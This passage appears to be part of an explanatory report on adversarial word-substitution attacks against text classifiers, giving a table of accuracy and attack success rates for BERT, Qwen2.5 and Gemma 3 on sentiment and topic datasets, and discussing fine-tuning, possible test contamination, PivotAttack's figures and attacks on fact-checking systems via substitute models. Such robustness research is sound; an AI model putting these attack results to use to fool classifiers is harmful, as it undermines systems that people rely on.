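| MR | 71.5%, 62.2% | 79.7%, 44.1% | 97.0%, 32.1% |
| SST-2 | 61.0%, 54.6% | 85.3%, 52.6% | 95.8%, 29.6% |
| Amazon | 79.7%, 34.9% | 88.5%, 21.8% | 97.1%, 6.5% |
| Yelp | 81.7%, 39.8% | 89.0%, 16.1% | 98.3%, 3.9% |
| Yahoo Answers | 19.6%, 88.7% | 23.7%, 93.5% | 64.0%, 46.2% |

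Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 harder to fool on every dataset. Attacks also succeeded less often against the fine-tuned model than against BERT on the four sentiment datasets, though the difference on SST-2 was only one percentage point. The choice of attack mattered much less than the choice of model. On Yelp, all eight attacks had success rates between 2.9% and 3.9% against the fine-tuned model.

The 97.0% accuracy on MR is surprisingly high, as BERT reached only 85.0% in the same paper. Some of the test reviews may have been in the training data, which could make the model harder to fool on them.

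The highest success rates, on Yahoo Answers, are the least informative because there were few correct answers to attack. With prompts alone, the two models chose the right topic for only 20% to 24% of the texts, and random guessing would reach 10%. Every success rate in the paper is also higher than the model's original error rate, as it would have to be if original errors counted as successes. If they did, PivotAttack changed about 17 correct answers per 100 texts for Qwen2.5 and 8 for Gemma 3, so its success rates on correctly classified texts were 73% and 42%, instead of 93.5% and 88.7%.

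Gemma 3 is the only clearly identified 2025 model in these three papers. It has 1 billion parameters, so its results are a poor guide to how the largest models of 2025 and 2026 would perform.

Systems that retrieve evidence before classifying a claim may resist single-word swaps. Bethany and colleagues found that word- and character-level attacks on modern fact-checking systems succeeded at most 3.9% of the time. However, those attacks needed scores, so the researchers ran them against substitute models.
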